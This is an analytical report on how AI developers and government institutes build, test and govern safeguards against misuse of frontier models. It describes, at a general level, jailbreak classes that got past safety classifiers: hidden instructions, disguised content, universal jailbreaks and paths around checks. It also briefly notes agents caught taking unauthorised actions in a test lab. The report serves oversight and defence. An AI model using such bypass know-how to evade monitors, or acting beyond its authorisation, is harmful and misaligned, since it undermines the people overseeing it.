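| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then combined score | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

A serious bypass here is one that drew reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. The computing figures compare the classifiers with each other, not with the model they protect. If the older pair added about 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, as in 2025, the final system would add less than 1%.

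The cost saving is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. Red-teamers found one serious bypass of the final system in about 198,000 queries. At the older pair's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Red-teamers in the reward programme found no universal jailbreak for either two-stage system, but experts outside the programme found some for the earlier one, using automated tools and a lot of effort. AISI and CAISI also attacked versions of the system.

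Most of the fall in false positives must have come from something other than the new design, such as where the developers set the thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. Outsiders cannot check these refusal rates, because only Anthropic has access to the traffic.

### The safety margin

A classifier outputs a score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which to block. Suppose most harmful requests score above 0.6 but a few score as low as 0.3. A threshold of 0.6 would miss those few. Lowering it to 0.3 would catch them, but would also block the many harmless requests that score between 0.3 and 0.6, which are called the safety margin.

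Anthropic blocks some cyber requests only as a precaution, and this margin is much larger in Fable 5 than in any of its earlier models. A large margin limits what a narrow jailbreak can achieve, because someone who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only these precautionary requests, not the dangerous ones. Anthropic considers every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 minor in this sense, including the one that led to the model's suspension.

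This defence works only if an attacker has to cross the margin to get a dangerous request answered. A classifier may score a cleverly disguised request for an exploit as completely safe, and widening the margin wouldn't stop that request.

Developers can also easily widen the margin when they are in a hurry. To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported bypass and accepted that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

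Anthropic has since narrowed the margin. It says that with Fable 5.1, the cyber safeguards intervened about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. If the two measurements are comparable, the further 60% cut in Fable 5.2 would leave about 16% of the earlier number of interventions. Help Net Security reports that interventions across all topics fell by about 55% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

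Such relative figures don't show how many harmless requests the classifiers still block. The clearest absolute figure is still the one from Fable 5's launch, fewer than 5% of sessions. It isn't directly comparable to the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues reported, because a session can contain many requests and Fable 5's classifiers covered almost all of biology and much of cybersecurity, while the earlier system covered only weapons.

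Anthropic has published less about how often attacks on these newer classifiers succeed. It says that an outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful cyber requests in single messages, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and that the model complied with none of them. This is good evidence that the model resists casual attackers, but much weaker evidence that it would resist an expert who can spend weeks on a new method and spread the attack over a long conversation.

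### Falling back to a weaker model

As of November 2026, a weaker Claude model answers blocked requests, and the system notifies the user of the switch. The model is Opus 4.8 for cyber requests and Opus 5 for biology requests.

If the dangerous uplift comes from what only the strongest model can do, an answer from a weaker fallback model gives an attacker little that was not already available. A harmless user whose request is wrongly flagged still gets help. This makes false positives less disruptive, so the developer can tolerate more of them. But the fallback has to remain safe enough to answer, so a developer that upgrades it must test it for the same dangers.

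An independent test gives an idea of what scientists lose when a model refuses a question and they get no answer at all. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 answered 93.18% of the graduate-level questions in GPQA Diamond correctly, which put it in second place. When the testers counted refusals as failures, its score fell to 55.56% and its rank to 94th.

The loss is smaller with a fallback. On the AI agent test Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks that the safeguards diverted to it. Differences in task difficulty may explain some of that gap. Diversion reduced the combined score to 22.0%, below the 24.0% of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

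Telling the user about the fallback also tells an attacker which requests triggered the classifier, but keeping quiet is worse for everyone else. A researcher who doesn't know that a safeguard has weakened an answer may mistake it for the model's best work. At Fable 5's launch, some of its safeguards altered the model's answers to questions about AI research without informing the user. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* criticised this, and within days Anthropic switched to a classifier like those it used in other fields. The author welcomed the change but thought it did not fully restore trust.

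### Why a block needs less evidence than a ban

Because real attackers are rare, most of the nuclear classifier's flags were likely to be wrong. This rarity also limits what a developer can do with a flag. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, 100 of them are malicious, and its classifier catches 95 of those.

| False-positive rate | Harmless conversations blocked per day | Malicious conversations blocked per day | Share of flags that are correct |
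|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | About 50,000 | 95 | About 0.2% |
| 0.05% | About 5,000 | 95 | About 2% |

Reducing the false-positive rate to a tenth makes a flag roughly ten times as informative, but 98 flags in 100 are still wrong.

This can be acceptable for blocking, because a harmless user only loses one answer or gets a somewhat worse one from the fallback model, and the system stops 95 malicious conversations. But if the developer banned every flagged account, it would ban about 53 harmless users for each malicious one at the lower rate, and about 526 at the higher rate. A person could lose months of work, and a business could lose a service its products depend on.

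A developer therefore needs more evidence before it bans someone. Repeated flags are an obvious source, but false positives are far from random. If they were random and occurred at the lower rate, a user with 20 conversations in a month would have about a one in seven million chance of getting three or more wrong flags that month. A three-flag rule would instead have banned many biologists when Fable 5 launched.

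A person or another system has to review what each flagged user was doing. If human reviewers spent five minutes on each flag, the lower false-positive rate would require about 53 people working eight-hour days, and the higher rate about 520. A low false-positive rate therefore makes careful review affordable and also spares users annoyance.

Review also gives the developer a second chance to catch the five malicious conversations a day that the classifier misses, because the classifier may have blocked earlier requests from the same attacker.

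### Reviewing stored conversations

Some misuse is invisible in any single conversation because a person can divide a harmful project into harmless-looking tasks and spread them over several sessions and accounts. Anthropic argues that detecting this requires keeping conversations long enough to compare them, so it introduced a new retention rule with Fable 5.

Under the rule, Anthropic stores every request and answer for at least 30 days. It then deletes the data automatically, unless it is investigating a safety problem or the law requires it to keep the records. Some business customers previously had agreements under which the company kept nothing. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models covered by the rule as of November 2026: the Fable and Mythos versions of 5, 5.1 and 5.2.

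Automated systems scan the stored conversations for harmful content. Anthropic says it logs all human access to the data, which it uses to study new jailbreaks and reduce false positives but not to train new models. Customers have to take most of this on trust because they can't observe what happens inside the company.

Storing users' conversations considerably reduces their privacy. People put medical questions, legal problems and unpublished research into chatbots, and a store of such material is an attractive target for thieves. Regulated businesses such as banks and law firms may also have to tell clients that another company now holds their data, amend contracts, and ensure that only authorised people see privileged documents.

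After consulting more than 100 customers, Anthropic offered them an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer can keep the stored conversations in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems still look for patterns of misuse over time, but they send any warnings to the customer, whose staff can investigate, so no Anthropic employee needs to read the conversations. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August 2026.

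This arrangement works well for a customer such as a bank whose employee has lost a password. It is less effective if the customer itself is doing the harm, because the warnings then go to the culprit. Its effectiveness therefore depends heavily on how carefully Anthropic chooses who may use it.

The system began rolling out in phases in autumn 2026. In the meantime, eligible customers can use the Fable models for internal business with no retention. The classifiers still check each request, but without stored records nobody can later connect suspicious requests made over several weeks. In June, Anthropic had described retention as an essential part of its defence, so this is a real, if temporary, concession. The risk may be modest if the eligible customers are mostly large, well-known companies.

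### Trusted access

A classifier that blocks penetration testing also blocks the people companies pay to do it. Trusted access addresses this by changing the safeguards for particular users.

Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders and providers of critical software. The company now runs a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, and Help Net Security reports that organisations can apply for Mythos through either. The life sciences programme loosens only the restrictions on biology, so a vetted biologist still can't use the model to write exploits.

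The US government helped to develop the life sciences programme and has a say in who gets access. The programme's first participants had enrolled by the time Anthropic published *Expanding support for scientists*. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, only a set of US organisations could use it, and the company was working with the government to extend access to others in the US and abroad.

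Besides its programme for life scientists, OpenAI has one for security professionals, Trusted Access for Cyber, which it began piloting in February 2026.

Vetting can establish facts that a classifier cannot infer from a request, such as who the applicants are, where they work and whether their job plausibly requires the blocked capability. It is much less useful for establishing whose permission a security tester has, because a professional tester may have permission to attack one company's network this week and a different one next week.

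Vetting cannot establish what an applicant intends, or will intend a year later. This limitation matters most for state weapons programmes, whose scientists may work at real institutions and can present dangerous work as ordinary research. Government intelligence about those institutions could be more useful than any check on an applicant's degree or employer.

Anthropic also gives people some of Mythos's abilities without vetting them for general access. Its Claude Security product uses Mythos 5.2 to scan a company's code for flaws and track whether the company has fixed them. Business customers can use it without joining the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic needs to know less about these customers because the product limits what they can do with the model.

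Stolen login details are more dangerous when the account has fewer safeguards, so a developer has good reason to monitor trusted users at least as closely as everyone else. Anthropic's retention rules are consistent with this, because the temporary option to store nothing covers the Fable models but not Mythos. Vetted users therefore accept more monitoring in return for fewer blocks.

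## Agreeing on terms: voluntary access, executive orders and legal powers

Anyone can attack a public chatbot, but an outsider can't test an unreleased model, or one without its safeguards, unless the developer provides it. Neither AISI nor CAISI has a legal right to demand such a model, so both rely on voluntary agreements with developers.

### What an agreement has to settle

The two sides have to decide which models the institute will test. Developers release many models a year, including cheaper versions of earlier ones, and a small institute can't test them all. If the agreement covers only the most capable models, whoever measures capability effectively chooses which ones get tested.

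The timing of tests affects how much a developer can fix before launch. Some flaws take weeks or months to fix, as Fable 5's overly broad biology classifier did. If testers find such a flaw five days before launch, the company must either postpone the launch or release the model with the flaw unfixed. But if they test much earlier, the safeguards may not be finished.

Testers usually need both a helpful-only model and the finished product. Sharing a helpful-only model is risky for the company because a thief would have no safeguards to defeat. The agreement must therefore also specify where the model runs and who can use it.

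Publishing a working bypass would help attackers, so testers have to keep some results confidential. But if they publish nothing, customers and other governments have only the developer's account of how the tests went.

The hardest term to agree on is what happens after a bad test result. If the result has no automatic consequence, the developer decides whether to release the model, and it usually has the most to lose from a delay. If the penalty is severe, the developer has a reason to show the testers as little as possible.

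### The US agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first US agreements in August 2024, which gave the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) access to major new models before and after release. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said that CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not say which terms had changed.

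The May announcement is much clearer about timing and access than about results. CAISI can evaluate models before and after release, including in classified settings, although developers don't always remove the safeguards first. The announcement mentions "voluntary product improvements" but contains no commitment to publish findings and no consequence for a developer that ignores them.

In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing some of its assessments, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). OpenAI had already urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Companies have reason to want a well-funded tester, because a good result from one is worth more to them than a good result from a tester nobody respects.

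### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that set up a second route for government testing, run mainly by security agencies. Section 3 of the Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design it. They had to consult NIST, CAISI's parent agency, but NIST does not lead the work. The route has four steps:

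1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold on it.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on exceeds the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, and a model above the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
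4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who get the model early.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered a week would still be within the order's terms. The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If partners received a model on 1 March and the public on 1 April, the government's early access could start no earlier than 30 January.

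The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not count as covered. CAISI's agreements are broader because they concern national security risks in general.

Section 3 states that it must not be read as authorising compulsory licensing or approval of new models. This protects developers only partly, because it does not limit the government's powers under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Fable 5.

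The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the NSA, an intelligence agency, will make the final decision rather than a civilian body such as NIST. It warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the classified threshold, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria. Foreign developers may also be reluctant to submit a model to an American intelligence agency, or their governments may be unwilling to let them.

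The government has a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret. Developers could train a model on published questions, deliberately or by accident, and its score would then be a poor measure of its ability. The questions might also show which attacks the NSA struggles to stop. But these reasons apply much less to the rest of the arrangement, such as how long the government keeps a model, which officials can use it and how a company can challenge a decision.

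The government has not published those terms either. CBS News reported in August that the framework was complete (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), and Stanciuc (2026) adds that officials had met the deadline and were discussing the next steps (*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026) (*The White House says its AI framework is done*). It had still not released the document on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and there is no sign that it had done so by early December.

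The secrecy may favour the largest companies, because a company that has read the terms can prepare for them months before a competitor that hasn't. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that the preview had largely left out open-source developers.

Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August, in a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026). They asked for the standards for restricting a model, the legal basis for doing so and the route for an appeal. They also asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk. They argued mainly that customers such as hospitals and allied governments may choose Chinese models if they can't predict whether American ones will stay available.

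Participation may also become less voluntary. Ropes & Gray expects that if most large developers take part, those that refuse will face informal pressure, and courts and customers may treat participation as the normal standard of care. There is some early evidence of such pressure. The senators note that on 26 June OpenAI limited public access to its new GPT-5.6 model after discussions with the administration. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, although this does not establish that officials threatened OpenAI.

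### The UK and the dispute over Mythos 5.1

AISI also tests models before release under voluntary agreements with major developers. These agreements worked well enough for AISI to publish an evaluation of an early Mythos model in April 2026. The arrangement came under strain in September, though some of what the press reported then remains unconfirmed.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
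| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access | Confirmed: AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the US had the model |
| Early September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra after AISI has tested it | Confirmed by a Cabinet Office spokesperson |
| 24 September | News breaks that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them | Politico, from unnamed sources |
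| 11 October | News breaks that the administration has reversed the request | The Telegraph |
| October | AISI is testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon | Confirmed by the UK's AI minister |
| 1 December | AISI publishes test results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Confirmed by AISI's publication |

The Financial Times reported that Mythos 5.1 was the first major model that a developer had kept from AISI before launch, and that UK officials feared American companies were becoming protectionist. In *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, The Next Web said it could not verify the story independently and noted that Anthropic had not publicly explained its decision. AISI's letter confirms the lack of access but not the motive. The restriction applied to every organisation outside the US, so Anthropic was probably not singling out AISI.

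The reported White House request would be more serious, because it affected two companies and came from a government. Politico traced it to the Office of the National Cyber Director. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) reports that an unnamed senior US official defended it by saying "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Neither company had replied to Kelly's questions by publication. If the official is right, the US had always expected to test first, and AISI's access to GPT-6 Astra earlier that month may have come after the American review.

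The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relays the Telegraph's report that developers could again share models with AISI before release. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then announced that AISI was testing the newest generation. In the remarks The Indian Express quoted, he named only Gemini 4 Argon, a model from Google, which is not one of the two companies in the Politico report. Ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. Narayan added that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

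The December results largely settle the question for OpenAI. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini* reports that the company said AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. It is less clear whether Anthropic has resumed giving AISI early access to its most capable models.

Some commentators say the loss of access lasted 17 days. That is exactly the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so the figure may reflect when journalists heard the news more than how long AISI went without a model.

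### Powers that do not depend on consent

The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model that took more than 10^25 computing operations to train. These developers must test their models for weaknesses, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

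Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

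These powers establish what follows a bad result, but they are weaker on timing. The law applies to models that a developer puts on the European market, and the Commission can evaluate one when documents are insufficient or when it is investigating a systemic risk. Such an evaluation is closer to an inspection than to the regular pre-release testing that AISI and CAISI do. A developer can also keep a model out of Europe.

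European access to Mythos has in practice depended on negotiation. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but The Next Web reported that it still did not have the newer Mythos 5.1. ENISA does not have the Commission's enforcement powers under the Act, so this case does not test the law.

US state laws mostly require disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. Outsiders can check a company's later conduct against these documents, but the act doesn't require developers to let the government test a model before its release.

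### The auditors in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that relies on private auditors. Each company agrees to monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for attempts to access computer systems in unintended ways. It must also have an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor to check it again, and an independent committee of its board to oversee both.

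Trump described the standards as "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The National Law Review points out that the accord has no legal force and includes no penalties. It sets no standards for the auditors' qualifications, independence or methods. Companies choose and pay their own auditors and need not publish the audits.

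Companies in other industries also appoint their own auditors, and businesses pay the financial auditors who examine them. But financial auditors must follow detailed public standards, and regulators can punish them if they don't. The accord lets companies appoint auditors but has no such rules, and without them an auditor's opinion gives little assurance.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, views the accord more favourably. It argues that companies can choose specialists without waiting for the government to license them, and can adapt their controls as the technology changes. It also argues that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be able to punish a company that breaks its public promises. This would give the accord some force, though nobody has tested the idea in court. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, also helps lead the task force Trump created to keep America ahead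 in AI, which might make him less willing to bring such a case.

Cato mainly criticises the accord for defining the companies' duties but not the government's powers. A company can't tell whether a favourable audit would protect it from legal action, or whether an unfavourable one could lead to another export-control order. A new developer that never signed the accord would have no obligations under it.

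On 3 December, each company agreed with administration officials to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports. The companies' minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and they aim to have their board committees meet by the same date. The auditors should therefore start work about a month before the standards they will check are due. That could be useful if they help write the standards, but they would then be partly auditing their own work.

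### The case for and against voluntary testing

Voluntary testing can go deeper than a legal inspection. A statute can require a company to hand over a model, but it can't easily make engineers spend weeks explaining their filters or lending testers their private tools. Engineers are more likely to do this if they expect help in return rather than a fine. An agreement is also quicker to change than a law, as CAISI's renegotiation of its agreements shows.

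AISI's December results illustrate what this cooperation can achieve. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), both OpenAI models completed a simulated attack on a company's network that AISI had spent five months building. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in just over five hours, without human help or the usual safeguards. A test of the public version alone might have missed this ability. AISI had expected the test to stay difficult for much longer. It shared the findings with the prime minister, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their defences.

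The same case also shows the limits of voluntary access. TRT Haber reports that AISI published its results two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI replied that the released version had stricter protections against high-risk cyber requests and required extra vetting for wider access. That response may be adequate, but the decision was left to OpenAI.

Critics' strongest objection is that a developer can withdraw its cooperation. After the Mythos 5.1 report, Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, told his followers that an institute "has no teeth" if it relies on developers to volunteer, and called for compulsory independent tests. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the episode a "worrying precedent", partly because AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI.

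A British law would solve only part of this problem. It could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, which would give a company with many British customers a strong reason to comply. But the most serious interruption reported so far came from the White House. If the US government told a company not to share a model and the British government told it to share, the company would probably obey the US government and delay its British launch, leaving Britain without the test or the model.

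Testers may also soften their criticism of a company if their institute needs access to its next model. There is little visible sign of this at AISI, whose staff caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in its laboratory in August. But softened criticism is difficult to detect from outside, because outsiders don't see the earlier drafts.

The UK government is becoming more dependent on the same companies in other ways. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* announced a research organisation with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Much of the companies' share is credits for using their models. The laboratory is separate from AISI and may do valuable work on vaccines and early detection of outbreaks. But it gives ministers more to lose if they confront either company over a safeguard.

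Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a think tank, expects American access to shrink, and considers any British strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years "unserious". Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) propose a less drastic response in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They credit AISI's tests before release with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but want the institute to depend less on this testing. They suggest that AISI develop Inspect, its free testing software, into a standard tool for the industry, help the UK's accreditation service certify private testing companies, and research ways to verify developers' claims.

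These activities could continue if access were lost again, but they can't fully replace it. A certified British company would need the same permission to test an unreleased American model. AISI might still be in a better position, because a developer that refused access for testing against a widely used and respected standard would have to explain its refusal to customers as well as to the UK government.

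### Proposals for compulsory testing

US lawmakers were working on mandatory rules before November. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a September draft that would have given AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. The proposals that followed differ mainly over who could stop a release and how much evidence that person or body would need.

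On 10 November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers of covered models to give the NSA pre-release access to them and information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would check whether a model had serious cyber capabilities or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days for the review, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release.

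Gottheimer argues that private testers can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His argument is strong for nuclear and biological risks, where much of the relevant knowledge is secret. His bill also addresses the complaint that a government could delay a model indefinitely, because a developer could go ahead if officials missed the deadline. But an understaffed agency would then let models through by default, including those that are hardest to assess.

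Anthropic has circulated a draft bill of its own. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a 5 November summary by the law firm Baker Botts, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review the largest developers. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent danger from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The danger would also have to be large enough to cause over $1 billion in damage or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

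Even then, the draft would allow only one federal agency, the Commerce Department, to suspend a model, and the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this design after its experience in June, though there are also disinterested reasons to want a judge to examine the evidence. The list of dangers is harder to defend because it leaves out chemical weapons, which both Anthropic's own safety thresholds and Gottheimer and Lawler's bill cover.

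The two proposals would probably treat a narrow jailbreak differently. Under the Gottheimer and Lawler bill, the NSA could recommend a fix during its review, and the developer would generally have to make it. Under Anthropic's draft, officials could block the model only by convincing a judge that the flaw might soon lead to a disaster. The bill could delay useful models over minor flaws, while Anthropic's draft could leave the government unable to act until the evidence is overwhelming.

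Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is revising the FRONTIER Act, which she wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that her version would expand incident reporting and override only state laws weaker than the federal rules. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes. The roundup also describes a plan from the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, that would let the government halt models with catastrophic risks and make AI companies liable for harm.

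Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, which makes some form of compulsory testing more likely. But Trump can still veto a bill, and his June order rejected licensing. The law firm Crowell & Moring finds support in both parties for compulsory rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing of any new law uncertain under divided government (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

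## Testing the safeguards together

A government institute with early access to a model can look for weaknesses in its safeguards while the developer still has time to fix them. The developer gives the institute a prototype of the safeguards, and the institute's testers try to get past them and report what worked. The developer then strengthens the safeguards, and the testers try again to see whether the fixes work.

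Testers nearly always find weaknesses in a model's safeguards. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that AISI has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Raconteur, a business magazine, reports that AISI made 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 unnamed models. These produced more than 62,000 harmful responses, about one for every 29 attempts, and no model resisted them all. A test is therefore most useful if the developer has time to act on the results.

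### Repairing a class of weakness

Testers of the chatbot that must not give away the endings of detective novels might find that it names the murderer to anyone who asks in Welsh. The developer could train its classifier to block that Welsh question, but the same question might still work in Basque. Training the classifier on examples in many languages would fix the whole class of weakness, but it would take longer.

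After a repair, the testers rerun the attack that worked. If it now fails, they know only that the developer has stopped that one attack, so they also try variations and look for new weaknesses. They need to repeat old attacks on later versions too, because retraining a classifier can bring back an old mistake. Software engineers call these repeated checks regression testing.

The developer also has to check, against its own users' conversations, that the repair doesn't block too many harmless requests.

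Early government tests gave developers little opportunity to fix problems. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it that October. They examined its biological, cyber and software-development abilities and how well its safeguards worked, and each institute ran its own tests. This was a single evaluation, but by 2025 both institutes were testing the same developers' safeguards repeatedly over several months.

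### What testers need to see

On 12 September 2025, Anthropic described this longer work in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), and OpenAI did so in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Both companies gave the testers far more access than a customer gets.

| Kind of access | Company that describes giving it | What testers can do with it |
|---|---|---|
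| Helpful-only models | Both | Find out what the safeguards are holding back |
| Several levels of protection | Both | Add safeguards one at a time and see which of them stops an attack |
| Prototype safeguards | Both | Find weaknesses before the public can use them |
| Details of the safeguards' design | Both | Concentrate on the parts most likely to fail |
| Detailed content policies | Both | Tell a real failure from an answer the developer allows |
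| Classifier scores | Anthropic | See how close a blocked attempt came to succeeding |
| The safety monitor's reasoning | OpenAI | See why the monitor missed something |
| Suspended account bans | OpenAI | Keep testing after attempts that would cost a real user their account |

A helpful-only model also helps testers judge how serious a jailbreak is. If a jailbroken model gives a vague or wrong answer, they can compare that answer with the helpful-only model's answer to the same question. A large difference means the jailbreak has recovered little of the hidden ability.

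Testers can find attacks that work faster if they see the classifier's scores. Suppose a classifier blocks everything that scores above 0.5, and a tester's first attempt scores 0.95 and the second 0.55. An ordinary user would see only that both were blocked, but the tester would know that the second had almost worked and was worth pursuing. The scores would also help a real attacker, which is a good reason to keep them private.

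The safety monitor in the table is a language model that checks for misuse. It writes out its reasoning before reaching a decision, and AISI's testers could read this reasoning to find mistakes they couldn't see from the decision alone.

This extra access makes a test less realistic. With account bans suspended, testers can develop an attack through hundreds of attempts that OpenAI would normally notice. OpenAI points out that malicious users would have a much harder time finding some of the weaknesses AISI discovered. Testing without bans is a good way to find weaknesses, but developers need a separate test with the bans switched on to measure how well the whole system would stop an ordinary attacker.

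It is less clear whether testers saw any training data. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that the companies shared it, but neither company mentions doing so.

### Anthropic's redesign

Anthropic's work with CAISI and AISI began with consultations and grew into regular testing. Each institute attacked several versions of Anthropic's classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 before the models' release, and continued testing afterwards. At the busiest times, Anthropic was in contact with them every day.

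Anthropic describes several kinds of weakness:

- Hidden instructions could mislead early classifiers. Anthropic patched these flaws.
- The classifiers failed to recognise some harmful content in disguised form. Anthropic improved its detection of disguised content and closed particular blind spots in its filters.
- The testers' own software turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using this result to improve its safeguards when it published its account.

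The most important discovery was a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges from the classifiers. Anthropic decided to restructure its safeguards rather than train the classifiers to recognise that particular method, because other attacks could have used the same underlying weakness.

Anthropic explains the redesign more by the jailbreak's breadth than by its severity, which is the reason CyberScoop gives. A design that allows many related attacks will keep failing if the developer blocks them one by one, while even a severe flaw may need only a small repair if its cause is narrow.

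Anthropic doesn't describe the new structure in its account. It may be the exchange classifier that replaced its separate input and output classifiers.

The institutes also questioned Anthropic's evidence for its assumptions about attackers, and its plans for monitoring and responding quickly to new threats. These questions are a useful addition to red-teaming because a classifier that resists every attack in a test can still be inadequate if the developer is wrong about who is likely to attack it.

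Anthropic does not say how many weaknesses the testers found, or which institute found which. The second omission matters because the overlap between two independent searches can provide a rough estimate of how many weaknesses both missed. Suppose one team finds 12 weaknesses and another finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The second team has found half of what the first team found, which suggests that its 10 are about half of a total of 20. Together the teams have found 16 different weaknesses, so about 4 remain. The true number would probably be higher, because both teams are more likely to find the easy ones.

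### OpenAI's three months with AISI

AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. The work continued through the July launch of ChatGPT Agent, which uses websites and other software on a person's behalf, and the August launch of GPT-5. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after each round of testing and set up special configurations so AISI could investigate particular problems.

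AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, about one a week. Some led OpenAI to change the product's software or how it enforced its policies, while others led it to retrain its classifiers. OpenAI also used a set of AISI's universal jailbreaks to check whether its monitoring system was improving.

AISI also found ways to get harmful content into or out of the product without triggering any check. Even a classifier that recognised dangerous biology perfectly couldn't have prevented this, because the content never reached it. Testers who examined only the model and its classifiers would probably have missed these flaws, which is a strong argument for testing the whole product.

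By the end of testing, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but developing them required sophisticated methods and triggered many warnings. OpenAI infers that its monitoring would probably have caught a real attacker and led to a ban.

That is reasonable for someone with one account, though AISI did this work with the ban system switched off. An organised group could spread its attempts across many accounts, as the companies that distil Anthropic's models do. OpenAI would then need to recognise that the accounts belonged to the same group.

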